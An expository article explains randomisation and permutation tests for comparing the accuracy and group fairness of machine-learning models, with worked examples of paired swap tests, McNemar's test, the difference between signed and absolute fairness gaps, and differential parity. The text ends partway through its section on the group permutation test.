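# Randomisation Tests for Differences in Fairness and Accuracy Between Algorithms

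## What is being compared, and where chance enters

Randomisation tests and permutation tests are significance tests that work by shuffling data. An analyst measures a difference between two things, then repeatedly shuffles the labels that would be interchangeable if chance alone had produced the difference, measuring it again each time. This shows how large a difference chance tends to produce, and whether the original difference is unusually large by comparison. Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman published the founding work in the 1930s, long before computers made so much shuffling practical. Machine-learning researchers now use the tests to compare algorithms on accuracy and on fairness between groups of people.

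Such comparisons need a test because two algorithms rarely score the same on a finite set of cases. Suppose a bank tries two credit models on 1,000 past applicants. One predicts 810 outcomes correctly and the other 800, but the more accurate model approves creditworthy men noticeably more often than creditworthy women. Either difference might disappear with another 1,000 applicants.

### Fitted models and learning algorithms

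A classifier is a rule that uses the recorded features of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, to assign it to a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". A learning algorithm builds such a rule from a training set, which is a collection of examples with known classes. Each run of the algorithm produces one fixed rule, called a fitted model. Running the same algorithm on different examples usually produces a different fitted model. Running it on the same examples with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, often does too.

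Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two imaginary products to explain why the distinction between fitted models and learning algorithms matters. A company that builds a single classifier into an instrument for classifying blood cells wants the most accurate classifier it can find, so it should compare fitted models. A company that sells an email program that learns to filter junk mail should compare learning algorithms, because the program will go on learning from the messages each user flags. A single good run would be enough for the instrument maker but could badly mislead the email company. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, makes the same distinction and suggests that researchers still handle such comparisons poorly. Of five papers that Williams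 reviewed for a recent leading conference, only one treated model comparison satisfactorily.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a fitted model classifies correctly. Because the model was fitted to the training set, its accuracy there overstates how well it will do on new cases. Analysts therefore hold back a separate test set. When data are too scarce for that, they use cross-validation. For example, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served once as the test set. This uses every case for both training and testing, but any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts. The ten scores are therefore not independent, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will give misleading results.

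### Measures of fairness

Group fairness measures compare how one fitted model treats two groups. Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant repays, 0 if not), Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the applicant's group, 0 or 1. Within each group a, three rates matter:

- selection rate: SR(a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)
- true positive rate: TPR(a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)
- false positive rate: FPR(a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

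A fairness gap is the difference in one such rate between the groups, for example TPR(0) − TPR(1). The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, so its gap has the same size and the opposite sign.

Demographic parity requires SR(0) = SR(1). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that it can rule out even a perfect predictor. If 60% of one group repay their loans and 40% of the other do, a model that predicts every outcome correctly has a selection-rate gap of 20 percentage points. They proposed equalised odds, which requires both TPR(0) = TPR(1) and FPR(0) = FPR(1), and a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only TPR(0) = TPR(1). A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions. Equalised odds involves two gaps, so summarising it in a single number means combining them, for instance by taking the larger.

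Hardt and colleagues also proved that all measures of this kind share a limit. Because they depend only on the joint distribution of Y, Ŷ and A, they can't distinguish two situations with the same joint distribution, even if most people would judge those situations differently. A significance test on a fairness gap has the same limit, since it gives evidence about whether the gap is real, not whether it is unjust.

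For binary outcomes and two groups, that joint distribution consists of eight numbers. Hardt and colleagues remarked that these can be estimated very accurately from samples when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced, so they left sampling error out of their analysis. However, real test sets are often far from balanced.

### Where chance enters

Dietterich listed four sources of random variation. The first is the choice of test cases, because two classifiers that would do equally well on the whole population can differ on a particular sample, especially a small one. The second is the choice of training cases, because adding or removing a few examples can make some algorithms produce a very different classifier. The third is randomness within many algorithms. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights, and Williams adds the order in which it processes its training examples.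 The fourth is that some recorded outcomes may be wrong. When an analyst randomly splits one pool of data into training and test cases, a new split changes both.

The sources of chance that matter depend on the comparison. For two fitted models, the training data and seed are already fixed, so only the test cases, including any errors in their labels, vary by chance. Every source matters when the comparison is between two learning algorithms, and the analyst has to run each algorithm several times to see how much its results vary. Nadeau and Bengio objected in 1999 that most significance tests then used to compare learning algorithms ignored the choice of training set.

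Chance affects fairness gaps more than accuracy because each group's rate is estimated from fewer cases. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value, and for a proportion p measured on n independent cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Accuracy is measured on the whole test set, while a group's true positive rate is measured only on the members of that group whose true outcome is positive. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) likewise computes a group's false negative rate as an average over its positive cases alone.

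Suppose a test set has 1,000 people, 900 in one group and 100 in the other, and 30% of each group have positive outcomes. The model's true accuracy is 80%, and so is its true positive rate in each group. The standard error of accuracy is then 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the true positive rate is 2.4 points for the larger group, which has 270 people with positive outcomes, and 7.3 points for the smaller group, which has 30. The gap between the two rates has a standard error of 7.7 points, six times that of accuracy. A model with no true gap would therefore show a gap of more than 7.7 points in roughly a third of such test sets. Most of this noise comes from the smaller group, so adding people to the larger one barely reduces it.

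### Eight cups of tea

A null hypothesis is the claim that an observed difference is due to chance alone, stated exactly enough for an analyst to calculate what chance would produce. Fisher's standard illustration involved Muriel Bristol, who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. Bristol knew the design and had to pick out the four cups with milk poured first.

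There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. If she could not tell the difference, her choice was unrelated to the true order, and each of the 70 orders was equally likely to be the true one. A perfect score therefore had a probability of 1/70, about 1.4%. Hemerik and Goeman (2020) point out in *Another Look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that this holds even if the taster has a favourite pattern, because the experimenter supplies the randomness. There are 16 ways to pick exactly three of the four cups correctly, so the probability of getting three or more correct is 17/70, about 24%. According to Emory University's *Milk, Tea, and Statistics*, Bristol reportedly got all eight cups right.

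Those probabilities are p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The analyst chooses a significance level in advance, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below that level. The false alarm rate of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. With eight cups and a 5% level, only a perfect score leads to rejection, so the false alarm rate is 1.4%, below 5%. At a 1% level, even a perfect score does not lead to rejection, so the power is zero however well the taster can tell the cups apart.

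Williams repeats the American Statistical Association's warnings that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure the size or importance of an effect. With enough test cases, even a difference in accuracy too small to matter will produce a tiny p-value.

### Shuffling data that nobody randomised

Fisher also described a thought experiment in which an investigator measures the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. The null hypothesis is that all 200 heights are independent draws from one distribution. The heights are then exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The investigator computes the difference between the two average heights, reassigns the 200 heights to the two nationalities in every possible way, and recomputes the difference each time. Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement is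 as likely as any other. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real one.

A test of this kind is essentially a test of exchangeability, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Rejection shows that exchangeability fails but not how it fails. It is therefore important to distinguish what DiCiccio and colleagues call the sharp null hypothesis, that whole distributions are identical, from the weak one, that they share a single summary, such as a mean or a rate.

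Exchangeability can also fail for reasons unrelated to either algorithm. In one of Williams's examples, classifiers judge from video whether a mouse is visible. The test set had 20,343 one-second examples from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, and neighbouring seconds are very similar. Williams averaged within each combination and counted 176 observations. Shuffling the seconds individually would have treated them as over 20,000 independent observations. Another remedy, given in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses permutation to calibrate its scores, is to restrict the shuffles so that they preserve clusters of related observations, for example by moving whole blocks.

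The 200 heights allow about 9 × 10⁵⁸ regroupings, far too many to list. Analysts therefore draw a random selection of shuffles, which makes the procedure a Monte Carlo test. If m is the number of shuffles and b the number that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The added 1 counts the real data. Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement is one more draw from the same pool, so there are m + 1 results in all and, ties aside, the real one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It ranks highest with probability 1/(m + 1), so that is the smallest valid p-value.

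Many programs have instead used the more obvious estimate, b/m, which raises the false alarm rate, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under the null hypothesis b takes each value from 0 to m with probability 1/(m + 1), so a test at level α that uses b/m rejects with probability (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level that is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, but even this small excess matters when someone runs many tests. In their example from genetics, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes yield around 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. An audit of many groups on many fairness measures has the same problem on a smaller scale.

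Random draws may repeat a shuffle or reproduce the original data, which makes the formula with the added 1 slightly conservative. More shuffles make the p-value more stable, but they do not always increase power. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that power follows a sawtooth as the number of shuffles grows, because the number of extreme shuffles allowed for a rejection rises only in whole steps. At the usual levels, the peaks fall where (m + 1)α is a whole number, so 999 shuffles are better than 1,000. By their bound, going from 999 to 1,000 at the 5% level lowers power by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also advise fixing the number of shuffles in advance.

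The bootstrap resembles shuffling, but it estimates how much the accuracy or the fairness gap would vary from one test set to another. From 1,000 test cases, the analyst draws 1,000 with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all, then recomputes the statistic and repeats. The spread of the results is the estimate. Shuffling simulates data in which the null hypothesis holds, whereas bootstrap samples keep any difference present in the data. The bootstrap does not need the two groups to be exchangeable, but its error rates are approximate. It is also less reliable for small groups, because if a group has 30 positive cases, every bootstrap sample draws on the same 30.

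### Permutation tests and randomisation tests

Statisticians have never agreed on how to use these two names. *On the term "randomization test"* (2023) reports that by about 1980 "randomization test" mostly referred to tests on data from randomised experiments, but that in recent decades many authors have again applied it to very general classes of tests. Hemerik and Goeman argue for keeping the names separate because the two kinds of test are valid for different reasons.

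A randomisation test, in their sense, relies on an actual random assignment, as with the cups. It is enough that the experimenter drew the true order at random from a known list and that, under the null hypothesis, the taster's answers are independent of that draw. If Fisher had struck one order off the list and drawn from the remaining 69, a test using those 69 would still be valid.

A permutation test, such as the one on heights, relies on random sampling from populations rather than random assignment. Its set of permutations must form a group in the algebraic sense: the set includes the permutation that changes nothing, it contains the inverse of each of its members, and performing any two members in succession gives another member. This guarantees that the full collection of rearranged data sets is the same whichever of them the investigator happened to observe. Without this property,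 the real data can stand out from the rearrangements even when the null hypothesis is true. Some geneticists used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each sample into the other. These do not form a group, and Hemerik and Goeman report that the resulting tests tend to produce far too many false positives.

Randomisation tests let researchers choose which assignment patterns to draw from, and this choice can affect the test's power. In a simulated trial with eight subjects, Hemerik and Goeman compared the usual design, which assigns four subjects to each treatment in one of 70 patterns, with a design that drew from 254 patterns and also allowed unequal group sizes. At the 1% significance level, the usual design had no power and the larger set had 70%. At the 5% level, the usual design had 97% power and the larger set had 93%.

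Identical shuffles can thus provide evidence of different strength. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, illustrate this with a hospital trial in Melbourne, in which six wards lost their weekend health services one after another in a random order. They compared patients' length of stay with and without the services. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the trial had randomised, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in means. Shuffling the patients' wards or their months of admission gave p-values that round to zero, but the trial had randomised neither, and the wards had different specialties, so there was little reason to think them exchangeable. When the statistic was adjusted for ward, shuffling the order of the wards did give evidence of an effect, with a p-value of 0.004.

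Comparisons of algorithms mostly resemble the heights example rather than Fisher's cups. A group permutation test shuffles group membership among the cases scored by one model, and it has to assume exchangeability because applicants are not randomly assigned to be men or women. The paired randomisation test randomly swaps two models' predictions on the same test case. Despite its name, it is strictly a permutation test, because chance did not decide which model made which prediction, though its swaps do at least form a group in the mathematical sense. Random seeds and random splits are closer to Fisher's cups because the experimenter does draw them at random, but that draw only justifies conclusions about the variation it creates and does not make two groups of applicants alike.

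## Swapping two models' predictions on the same test cases

Suppose two fitted models, A and B, have each made predictions for the same 100 test cases. The paired randomisation test measures how much the models' scores would tend to differ if chance alone had decided which model made which prediction in each case.

The table sorts the 100 cases by true outcome and by which model predicted it correctly. A positive case might be an applicant who repaid a loan.

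| Test cases | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, group 1 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Positive, group 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Negative, both groups | 35 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 50 |
| All | 69 | 11 | 3 | 17 | 100 |

A is right on 80 cases and B on 72, so A's accuracy is 8 percentage points higher. A also looks fairer, because its true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups (32 of 40 and 8 of 10), while B's is 0.80 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 2. Replacing B with A would apparently remove this 40-point gap.

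### One coin flip per case

The test has five steps:

1. Compute the statistic of interest from the real predictions, here A's accuracy minus B's.
2. Flip a fair coin for each test case. On heads, leave the two predictions alone. On tails, swap them, so that A gets B's prediction and B gets A's. The true outcome and the person's group stay with the case.
3. Recompute the statistic from the swapped predictions.
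4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, or work through every possible pattern of swaps.
5. Find the share of results at least as large as the real one, ignoring the sign if the test is two-sided. That share is the p-value. With random swaps, the real result counts as one of them.

On 86 of the 100 cases the models made the same prediction, so a swap changes nothing. Only the other 14 cases can affect the result, and there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns of swaps among them. A leads by 8 points or more when at least 11 of the 14 disagreements favour it. There are 364 ways for exactly 11 to do so, 91 ways for 12, 14 ways for 13 and one way for all 14, which makes 470. Another 470 patterns give B a lead of that size, so the two-sided p-value is 940/16,384, or 0.057.

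Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's exact test, and its oldest form dates from 1947. Because of the coin flips, the number of disagreements that favour A is a binomial variable, like the number of heads in 14 tosses. Kotawala (2026) also notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that the randomisation test and the exact binomial test coincide when each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers still use McNemar's test on language models. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), several models answered the same 268 research questions three times each, and a majority vote over the three runs decided whether a model got each question right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, and the difference between it and Opus had a p-value of 0.243.

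Keeping the pairs together makes a difference between the models easier to detect. An analyst who treated 80 and 72 as scores on two separate sets of 100 cases would get a p-value of about 0.18 instead of 0.057. Williams explains that some cases are hard for any model, and that comparing two models on the same case removes this source of variation. Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five open language models on four tasks from a public leaderboard. To detect a difference of the observed size, an unpaired test typically needed more than twice as many questions as a paired one (the median ratio was 2.15).

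### From maize plants to F-scores

Fisher used the same idea in 1935 on pairs of maize plants, one cross-fertilised and the other self-fertilised. If the method of fertilisation did not affect height, the difference within each pair could as easily have had the opposite sign. The full data set has 15 pairs and so 32,768 combinations of signs, according to *Multiple testing* (2026). Swapping two models' scores on a case also flips the sign of the difference between them, which is why many authors call this a sign-flipping test.

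Computers made the method practical for more complicated statistics. Eric Noreen's 1989 textbook on computer-intensive tests described a version that uses random shuffles. According to *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (2014), the organisers of the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of contests for programs that extract information from text, adopted it as their standard test for comparing two systems.

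*More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) brought the swapping test to a wider audience in language processing. Yeh compared programs that find grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true relations that a program finds. Precision is the share of the relations it reports that are true. The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A simple binomial test works for recall because its denominator, the number of true relations in the test set, is fixed, but the denominator of precision is the number of relations the program reports, which a swap can change.

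In Yeh's worked example, the first program had a precision of 49.5% and an F-score of 47.5%, and the second had 64.1% and 35.2%. They differed on 86 reported relations. Yeh randomly reassigned each of these to one program or the other and recomputed both measures, repeating this 1,048,576 times. The one-sided p-values were 0.025 for precision and 0.014 for the F-score. For precision, the two-sided version of the test gave a p-value below 0.04, while a standard chi-squared test, which treats the two programs' results as independent, gave one between 0.10 and 0.20.

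In Yeh's data, the two programs' successes were positively correlated in 49 of 50 comparisons, so the independence assumption nearly always failed. At a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who assumes independence overestimates the standard deviation of the difference by 41% and will miss many real differences. The same problem affects fairness measures built on precision within each group. No simple formula covers these measures, but the analyst can recompute them after every swap.

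### Why an exact test can be too cautious

The p-value of 0.057 in the example narrowly misses the usual 5% level, partly because 14 disagreements allow only a few possible p-values. The next more extreme split, 12 to 2, has a p-value of 0.013, so a test at the 5% level rejects only when the split is at least that extreme. Its false alarm rate, given 14 disagreements, is therefore 1.3% instead of 5%.

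In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) measured this loss by calculating error rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a 5% level, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommended a variant called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of outcomes exactly as extreme as the real one. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although no theorem guarantees this. McNemar's original large-sample formula, which compares (11 − 3)²/(11 + 3) with a chi-squared distribution, had an average rate of 4.3%. The rate went above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

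In the example, the mid-p value is 576/16,384, or 0.035, and the large-sample formula gives 0.033. With the continuity correction that many textbooks add, the formula gives 0.061. An analyst who tries all four methods can pick either verdict, so the method has to be chosen before seeing the data. The methods disagree less on larger test sets, but they can still give different verdicts. Kotawala compared two language models on 10,042 questions from a test of common-sense reasoning and found a difference of 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 by the large-sample formula and 0.054 by the exact test. It makes more sense to call such evidence borderline than to argue over whether it is significant.

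A small number of disagreements also limits how low the p-value can go, and no variant of the test can fully remove this limit. Reversing every swap gives a difference of the same size, so a two-sided p-value based on n disagreements cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) derives this bound for sign flips in general. With five disagreements the bound is 0.0625, so the exact test cannot find a significant difference at the 5% level, even if A is right on all five and the test set has a million cases.

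### The same swaps applied to a fairness gap

To test the gap in true positive rates between groups, the analyst makes the same swaps but uses the difference between the two models' gaps as the statistic. Each model's gap is its true positive rate in group 1 minus its rate in group 2. A's gap is 0 and B's is 40 percentage points, so the gaps differ by 40 points. Only swaps on positive cases where the models disagree can change these rates. There are eight such cases, four in each group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible swap patterns.

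A swap in group 2 moves the statistic more than a swap in group 1, because group 2 has a quarter as many positive cases. In units of one-fortieth (2.5 points), each disagreement in group 1 contributes +1 or −1 to the difference between the gaps, and each disagreement in group 2 contributes +4 or −4. In the real data, the four disagreements in group 1 cancel out and the four in group 2 all have the same sign, for a total of 16.

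Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022) devised a way to find the exact distribution of such a total without listing every pattern, in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*. It works whenever each case adds a whole number to the total. The simpler of their two algorithms starts with all the probability on a total of zero. It then takes the cases one at a time and splits the probability on each total equally between the new total if the predictions stay and the new total if they are swapped. Many patterns lead to the same total, so the list of totals grows more slowly than the number of patterns, which doubles with every case.

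After the four disagreements in group 1, the possible totals are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. After the four in group 2, the totals run from −20 to 20. Of the 256 patterns, 22 give a total of at least 16 in absolute value, so the two-sided p-value is 22/256, or 0.086. A 40-point gap disappears, but the evidence that this was more than luck is weaker than the evidence for an 8-point difference in accuracy.

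Most of this is due to the small group. The four disagreements in group 2 alone would give a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125, the smallest possible with four disagreements. The disagreements in group 1 lower it to 0.086 only because they break ties. When all four disagreements in group 2 favour the same model, the total reaches 16 in 11 of the 16 patterns for group 1, which gives 2/16 × 11/16 = 22/256. Of these 22 patterns, 12 match the real total exactly. A program that compares rounded decimals can miss exact matches, and missing all 12 would lower the p-value to 10/256, or 0.039. Comparing whole numbers avoids this error.

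For right-or-wrong scores, an analyst hardly needs the general algorithm, since two binomial distributions, one per group, give the same answer. The algorithm is more useful when one case holds many predictions, such as a sentence in which a program labels every word. The slower version takes time proportional to GN², where N is the number of cases and G is the most that one case can contribute. A faster version uses the fast Fourier transform to combine the distributions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. On simulated results for 10,000 sentences, it took about 0.1 seconds, a tenth of the time that 20,000 random swaps took. The F-score requires four running totals at once, which makes the running time grow roughly with the fourth power of GN, so random swaps remain the practical choice for it on large test sets.

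Zmigrod and colleagues also give an algorithm for random swaps, but it omits the added 1 that keeps p-values valid. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses sign flips for most of its comparisons, takes 10,000 random draws and adds the 1.

### Which null hypothesis the swaps test

Zmigrod and colleagues describe the test as making no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the measure of performance. This is true of the calculation, which can be run on any data and any statistic, but not of the interpretation of a small p-value. The swaps are justified under the sharp null hypothesis that the two models' results on a case are exchangeable, but the analyst usually cares about a weak null hypothesis, such as equal accuracy or an equal gap.

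For accuracy, the hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate is the same as the hypothesis that their paired scores are exchangeable. Each test case has four possible results: both models right, only A right, only B right, or both wrong. A's accuracy is Pr(both right) + Pr(only A right), and B's is Pr(both right) + Pr(only B right). If the accuracies are equal, then Pr(only A right) = Pr(only B right), so swapping the two models leaves all four probabilities unchanged. The test of accuracy is therefore exact in the sense that its false alarm rate cannot exceed the chosen level. This argument assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population.

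Scores on a finer scale, such as the probability that a model assigned to the true outcome, lack this property. Two models can have the same average score while one is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse. The differences then average zero but are not symmetric around it, so the test is only approximate, though the approximation improves with more cases. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that the false alarm rate approaches the intended level even if the flipped quantities are very skewed, as long as each has a mean of zero. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) has a similar result, also for independent quantities with mean zero.

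That condition about the mean fails for a fairness gap. Suppose B's true positive rate is higher than A's by the same amount d in both groups. The gap is then the same for both models, so the weak null hypothesis is true. But B is right more often than A on positive cases, so their predictions are not exchangeable.

Each positive case scores +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. If the group has n positive cases and the models disagree on a positive case with probability π, the scores have mean d and their squares have mean π. The true sampling variance of the change in the group's rate is therefore (π − d²)/n. Random swaps give each score a random sign, which makes the mean zero but leaves the squares unchanged, so the variance across swaps is about π/n. This overstates the true variance by about d²/n in each group. The analyst therefore compares the real result with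 a distribution that is too wide, which makes the test conservative.

The excess is often small. If the models disagree on 20% of positive cases in each group and B raises both rates by 10 points, a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 4.4% in large samples. The excess matters more when one model dominates the other. If they disagree on 30% of positive cases and B is right in every disagreement, the false alarm rate falls to about 1.9%, and the test also loses power. Dividing the difference by its own standard error before and after each swap removes the excess in large samples. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) proves a similar result for paired data, showing that the studentised test stays exact under the sharp null hypothesis and becomes approximately valid under the weak one.

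The unadjusted test remains exact for the narrower claim that each group has the same true positive rate under both models. Rejecting that claim because of a large difference in gaps gives good evidence that the models' true positive rates differ for at least one group. An analyst can guarantee little more than this when a group has only ten positive cases, because the large-sample calculation above is unreliable at that size.

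All of this requires the cases to be independent. Yeh raised the problem of dependent cases in 2000 but left it open. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, the model ranked fourth led the fifth by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect such a lead with 80% power. But the lead came largely from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. Keeping each subject's questions together as a cluster means flipping one coin per subject, which leaves 16,384 possible patterns of swaps however many questions there are. In a fairness audit, the clusters might be repeated applications by one person or patients at one hospital.

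### Signed and absolute gaps

So far each gap has had a sign, positive when the model favours group 1. Many audits report only the gap's size, because their aim is to find which model has the smaller gap, regardless of which group it favours. Running the same test on the difference between the two absolute gaps is safe only when both models favour the same group.

In the example, both models missed the same two positive cases in group 2. If both models had got one of these cases right, each model's rate in group 2 would rise by 10 points, and if they had got the two cases right, it would rise by 20. The models' disagreements would be the same either way.

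| Positives in group 2 that both got right | A's gap | B's gap | p-value, signed gaps | p-value, absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as in the example) | 0 | +40 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 5 | −10 | +30 | 0.086 | 0.47 |
| 6 | −20 | +20 | 0.086 | 1 |

The signed test depends only on the disagreements, so it doesn't change, but the test on absolute gaps changes greatly. In the last row, A's gap is as large as B's but favours the other group, so the difference in size is zero and stays zero whichever predictions are swapped.

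A swap moves a correct prediction from one model to the other, so the total number of correct predictions stays the same. As long as the denominators are fixed, as they are for true positive, false positive and selection rates, the sum of the two models' gaps also stays the same. If the gaps are a and b, the difference between their sizes, | |a| − |b| |, equals the smaller of |a − b| and |a + b|. When the gaps have the same sign, it equals |a − b|, which the swaps vary, and the signed and absolute tests give the same two-sided p-value. When they have opposite signs, it equals |a + b|, which the swaps hold constant. But a + b does vary from one test set to another, so in this case the swaps don't measure the noise in the difference being tested.

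Comparing absolute gaps can produce false alarms as well as missed differences. Suppose two groups have 1,000 positive cases each. Model A has true positive rates of 0.55 and 0.50, model B has 0.50 and 0.55, and they disagree on 10% of the positive cases in each group. Both models have a gap of 5 points, but in opposite directions. Across test sets, the sum of the two estimated signed gaps has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Across swaps, the difference between the signed gaps has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the test on absolute gaps rejects whenever the sum is more than about 2.8 points from zero. In roughly half of all test sets, an auditor using this test would therefore conclude that one model had a smaller gap than the other, when the gaps were equal in size. The models do treat the groups differently, so rejecting would be correct in a test on signed gaps.

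Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, point out that when an auditor compares an updated model with the original on the same cases, the disagreements alone do not determine the absolute gaps, as in the table above. They also show that pairing can make the comparison less precise. Errors that the two estimates share tend to cancel when both models favour the same group, but add up when the models favour opposite groups.

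Estimates of an absolute gap also tend to be too high. If the true gap is zero, positive and negative estimates would cancel out on average, but taking absolute values makes them all positive. In one of Ceross and Zhu's calculations, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points, with 500 positive cases in one group and 2,000 in the other. The estimate for the original model is too high by 2 points on average, while the estimate for the updated model is almost unbiased. The estimated increase therefore averages about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten reporting periods makes the estimate more stable but does not remove this bias.

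Testing the signed difference avoids these problems, provided that the auditor checks the signs before saying which model is fairer. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's rate under both models, because a gap can close when the better-off group does worse. In the 100-case example, the gap closed because group 2 rose from 0.40 to 0.80 while group 1 stayed at 0.80.

### Differential parity

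*Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2026) compares two sets of decisions about the same people, made by humans or by models, without first settling what a fair decision would be. Its criterion, differential parity, holds if the difference between the two decisions about a person is statistically independent of the person's group. Suppose one recruiter rates every woman one point higher than a colleague does and every man two points lower. The first recruiter favours women relative to the second, but the ratings alone cannot establish which of the two is fair.

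To test the criterion, Yu and colleagues subtract one model's decision from the other's for each person and compare the average difference in the two groups. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances. In the example's 50 positive cases, the average difference is 0 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, so this tests the same 40-point change in the gap as the swaps did. The p-value is about 0.04, compared with 0.086 from the swaps. Welch's test measures each group's spread around its own average, which removes the surplus d² from the variance. However, it relies on a large-sample approximation that is doubtful for ten cases.

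Independence means that the whole distribution of differences is the same in both groups, a sharp null hypothesis, but Welch's test compares only the averages. Shuffling group membership among the 50 differences would test the criterion directly. This allows one model to be better overall, as long as it is better in the same way for both groups. In the example, the shuffle gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest of the three, but this overstates the evidence for an unequal average gap because the shuffle also assumes that the differences are equally variable in both groups. Here they vary more in the smaller group, which makes a large difference in averages more likely than the shuffles suggest.

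Yu and colleagues tried their method on 5,500 photographs of faces that 60 people had rated for beauty. They compared three of the raters with one another and with the average of all 60, and counted a relative bias only if the p-value was below 0.05 and the standardised difference was at least 0.2. They treated the results on the full set of photographs as the truth, then repeated the test on 10,000 random halves of the set. The paired test detected the relative biases at least 88% of the time, and detected a bias that was absent from the full set at most 4% of the time. An unpaired version, which compares each rater's group averages without matching photographs, detected one of the biases only about half the time.

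Those figures somewhat overstate how well the paired test performs. Each half-sample is part of the full data used to define the truth, so the half-sample and full-data verdicts would agree more often than verdicts from separate samples. The unpaired test missed that bias mainly because of the cut-off for the standardised difference. On the full data, its p-value was also close to zero, but its standardised difference was 0.20, right at the cut-off, because the unpaired test divides the same difference by a larger spread.

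Two people often decide different cases, so their decisions can't be compared case by case. Yu and colleagues then train a model on the first person's decisions and use its predictions in place of the decisions that person didn't make, correcting for the model's errors in each group. In 20 random splits of the photographs, this method had a false alarm rate of 9.5% and missed 7.5% of the biases, while the unpaired comparison had no false alarms but missed 64%.

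They also studied admissions to a PhD programme at the Rochester Institute of Technology, where five committee members rated 148 applicants in 2022 and five rated 174 in 2023 before agreeing on a joint rating. In both years, the same member rated applicants with a US degree about half a standard deviation lower, relative to other applicants, than the committee did. Yu and colleagues suggest warning that member about the bias. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the difference appeared in both years, even though they tested 15 pairs of ratings each year without correcting for the number of tests. It is less clear that the member was at fault, since the bias could instead be in the committee's joint ratings.

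## Shuffling group membership to test the gap within one model

Swapping predictions compares two models. An auditor often has only one model and wants to know whether its gap between two groups is larger than luck in the test cases would produce. The group permutation test leaves every prediction and every true outcome in place and reassigns people to groups at random:

1. Compute the gap from the real data, for example one group's false negative rate minus the other's.
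2. Shuffle the group labels among the test cases, so that each group keeps its size but not its members.
3. Recompute the gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count the shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

The test shuffles group membership without rerunning the model, so each prediction still reflects the person's real group if the model uses it as an input. The test therefore differs from an experiment that changes the name or sex on an application to see whether the decision changes.

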